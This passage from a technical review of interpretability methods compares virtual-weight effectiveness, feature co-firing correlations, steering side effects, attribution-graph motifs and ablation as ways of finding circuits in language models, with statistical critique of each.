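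Their main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model has to complete with "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any next token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. So whenever this weight changes a prediction, it takes probability away from the right answer. The weight was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness removed "utions" from the top of the list and put "E" second, behind "T", which is the more likely continuation.

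Large weights aren't always misleading. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text were to pieces of Chinese characters and the Chinese full stop, and these weights were helpful.

For a weight w that leads directly to a possible next token, effectiveness is

½ × w² × E[s² × p × (1 − p)]

where s is the source's activation and p is the probability the model gives to that next token. The average is largest when the source is active on tokens where the outcome is both plausible and uncertain. It therefore plays much the same role as the co-firing multiplier in ERA, and it also keeps the source's frequency. With everything else equal, a source that fires a hundred times as often has a hundred times the effectiveness. Turner and colleagues treat ERA and TWERA as proxies for effectiveness and report that a modified version of expected attribution gave quite similar results.

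The comparison with helpfulness offers some support for measuring contribution. In each of the six groups of weights that Turner and colleagues studied, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among moderately effective weights, however, helpful and harmful ones were thoroughly mixed. The researchers didn't test whether a score that corrects for the source's frequency would do better or worse.

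Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats, which lowers that probability by about 7%. Choosing which weights to remove by size instead raised the loss far more. Most virtual weights are therefore dispensable, but even the remaining 15% number about 50 million, many times the number of parameters in the original model.

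In their random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. If the other 87.3% had been pure noise, half of them, about 44% of the sample, would also have come out positive. Better evidence is that tens of percent of the weights were significantly helpful at the 95% level, compared with about 2.5% expected from noise. The total benefit of the helpful weights was also about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones.

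For weights into features, Turner and colleagues accounted for inhibition by recalculating the target's activation as if the weight were absent. In the earlier example, the target's input would rise from −2 to 3 and it would start firing, so this method counts the inhibitor's effect in keeping it silent. One feature in their model fires on line breaks in code. Its largest positive weights came from positions in the text, but a second path through attention almost cancelled them, leaving a nearly constant input. The most important connections included strong negative ones from other kinds of white space, which stop the feature from firing on spaces and tabs and which a ranking based on co-firing would have missed.

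All this was possible because the model is tiny. Even there, measuring helpfulness for every weight took too much computation, and Turner and colleagues expect larger models to need substitutes that take less computation, such as ERA and TWERA.

### Circuits from a single prompt

Another approach links features by co-firing, without using the weights. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, ran Gemma 2 2B on short prompts, such as one that gives three countries with their capitals and then asks for the capital of China. In each layer, they selected every SAE feature that was among the five most active on any token. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt correlated above 0.9. They then dropped features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in general text and treated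 each remaining connected group as a component.

A correlation of 0.9 is less impressive in these prompts, which have only about 30 tokens, than it would be over a million tokens. If two features each fire once in a 30-token prompt and their positions are unrelated, they fire on the same token one time in 30. When they do, their correlation is exactly 1, however strong the activations are. If they fire on different tokens, it is −1/29.

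Single firings would be common here because the method keeps rare features. A feature that fires independently on 1% of tokens, and fires at least once in the prompt, has about an 86% chance of firing only once. If 60 such features in one layer and 60 in the next each fired once at random positions, about 120 of the 3,600 pairs would be perfectly correlated by chance.

The threshold is still unreliable for real firings, which aren't scattered at random, because features can correlate without affecting each other. The word "China" occurs once in the prompt, so any features that respond only to that token will correlate perfectly, whether or not one affects the other. Neighbouring layers also share most of the contents of the residual stream, so two features in those layers may be responding to the same information.

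Deng and colleagues have better evidence than the correlations. They set the features of one component to zero, raised those of another, and checked whether the model gave the answer that the change should produce. When they asked for China's language after removing the China component and strengthening the one for Nigeria, the model answered "English". These are the success rates for changing the concept (such as the country), the relation (such as capital or language), or both:

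| Task | Concept | Relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

On country facts, changing only the most influential feature for each concept or relation succeeded 83%, 83% and 75% of the time. The components were also fairly specific. Removing the components for one country fact left the model's accuracy on others at 100%, but removing verb components cut accuracy on all three tasks to between 63% and 73%.

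These experiments address the correlations' most serious weakness, because features that overlapped by accident would be unlikely to turn Chinese into English. The steering prompts were also worded differently from the ones used to find the components. For country facts and translation, Deng and colleagues kept only the features that reappeared across several prompts for the same concept or relation. Three independent coincidences, each with a one in 30 chance, would occur together once in 27,000 tries, but prompts built from the same template aren't independent. For the verb task, which had the lowest success rates, they used components from individual prompts.

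But the experiments test groups of features, not the links within them. Deng and colleagues also removed features one at a time, which shows how much each affects the answer but not whether it affects the feature it is linked to. They chose components partly by hand, and for country facts they picked those whose removal changed the output in the most fitting way. A useful control would be groups of the same size, from the same layers, that fire on the same tokens but are chosen without regard to correlation. If those steered the model equally well, the correlation threshold of 0.9 would have added little beyond the fact that all the features respond to "China".

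### Does co-firing predict side effects?

Steering one feature often disturbs others. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* tested whether co-firing predicts which features cause such side effects, using 300 features in each of four models. For each feature, the experiment added the feature's decoder direction at the last token of various texts and measured stability and collateral. Stability is how consistently the addition changes the model's predictions from one text to another. Collateral is the number of later features whose activation changes by more than 0.05.

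A simple statistical model then predicted both from different kinds of information about the feature. The table gives the rank correlation for three of the models between predicted and measured values on features held out from training.

| Model | Outcome | Firing rate | Co-firing | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Stability | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 small | Collateral | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
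| Pythia-70M | Stability | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-70M | Collateral | −0.05 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Stability | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Collateral | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

Co-firing was a weak predictor throughout. The encoder and decoder directions did better in every row except collateral in Pythia. In the fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, co-firing predicted stability slightly better than the directions did (0.21 compared with 0.15) after the analysis controlled for effect size and activation strength.

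The weak results may be due more to the measure than to co-firing itself. The measure doesn't correct for how common a feature's partners are, so a partner that fires on half of all texts counts heavily for every feature. The co-firing rates are also noisy because the average GPT-2 feature fired in only about 18 of the 2,048 texts. Most importantly, the experiment measures how much disturbance a feature causes, not which features it disturbs. A direct test would check whether the pairs with high lift are the ones in which steering one feature changes the other.

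Even then, the raw virtual weights may predict the side effects of steering better than weights filtered by co-firing. For a small change, the effect of steering on a later feature depends on how closely the added direction matches that feature's input weights, which is close to the definition of a virtual weight. Steering can also activate a feature in texts where it would never normally fire, so an interference weight between features that never fire together in ordinary text could then have an effect. Filtering by co-firing would have removed those weights.

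### Motifs in attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues mostly avoid interference by drawing an attribution graph for one prompt at a time. Each graph contains only features active on that prompt, and each link's strength is the source's activation times its weight to the target, including paths through attention. In *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution*, Kenney looked for small recurring patterns in 99 such graphs. The most prominent was the feedforward loop, in which A feeds B and both feed C.

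Kenney's random baseline rewires each graph but preserves each node's number of incoming and outgoing links and keeps all links pointing downstream. This is the network version of shuffling a firing table with its row and column totals fixed. Comparing against this baseline rules out a few highly connected features accounting for all the loops.

Random rewiring doesn't rule out loops that come from similar features. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt about Copenhagen for which transcoders trained on separate layers gave a long chain of features that all represented Copenhagen. If seven such features each fed all the later ones, they would form 35 feedforward loops, although the model would only be strengthening one signal. Rewiring breaks up the similarity, which makes the loops look remarkable. A cross-layer transcoder merged the same chain into features in the first layer, which suggests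 that the number of loops depends partly on the dictionary. A stricter baseline would swap links only between features with similar directions, or count each chain of near-duplicates once.

### What ablation tests

Ablation means setting a feature to zero and running the rest of the model again. Co-firing compares tokens on which A happens to fire with tokens on which it doesn't, and those tokens may differ in many other ways. Ablation compares the same token with and without A. The two can disagree in either direction:

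| Relation between A and B | Lift | Result of removing A |
|---|---|---|
| Both respond to the word "bank" | high | B is unchanged |
| A is active everywhere and supplies part of B's input | 1 | B weakens or falls silent |
| A keeps B silent | 0 | B starts to fire |
| A and a near-duplicate both feed B | high | B weakens but may keep firing |

The features in the first row are like species that share islands without interacting, and no null model for the firing table can distinguish this row from the last one. In the second row, there is a real influence between the features, but no test of co-firing could detect it.

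Ameisen and colleagues asked their model which sport Michael Jordan plays. One group of active features represented Jordan and another represented sport in general. Suppressing either group had a large effect on the answer "basketball" but a smaller effect on the other group. The two groups were active together and contributed to the same answer, but mostly through separate paths.

Ablation can also test a whole set of proposed connections. Ameisen and colleagues calculated how strongly each feature should influence another through all paths in the attribution graph, then removed the first feature and measured the change in the second. The predicted influences and the measured changes had a rank correlation of 0.72. This is much better evidence for the connections than any co-firing score, because it comes from changing the model instead of observing it.

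Attribution graphs describe a simplified copy of the model. Making the same change to the copy and the original has reasonably similar effects one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the effects diverge over further layers. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they miss any influence that works by changing which tokens the model attends to.

A negative result from ablation is also ambiguous. In the last row of the table, suppose B needs an input of 1 to fire and gets 1.5 from each of two near-duplicates. B stops firing only if both are removed, so a researcher who removed them one at a time and checked only whether B fired would conclude that neither matters. Lists of co-firing features help researchers choose which features to remove together.
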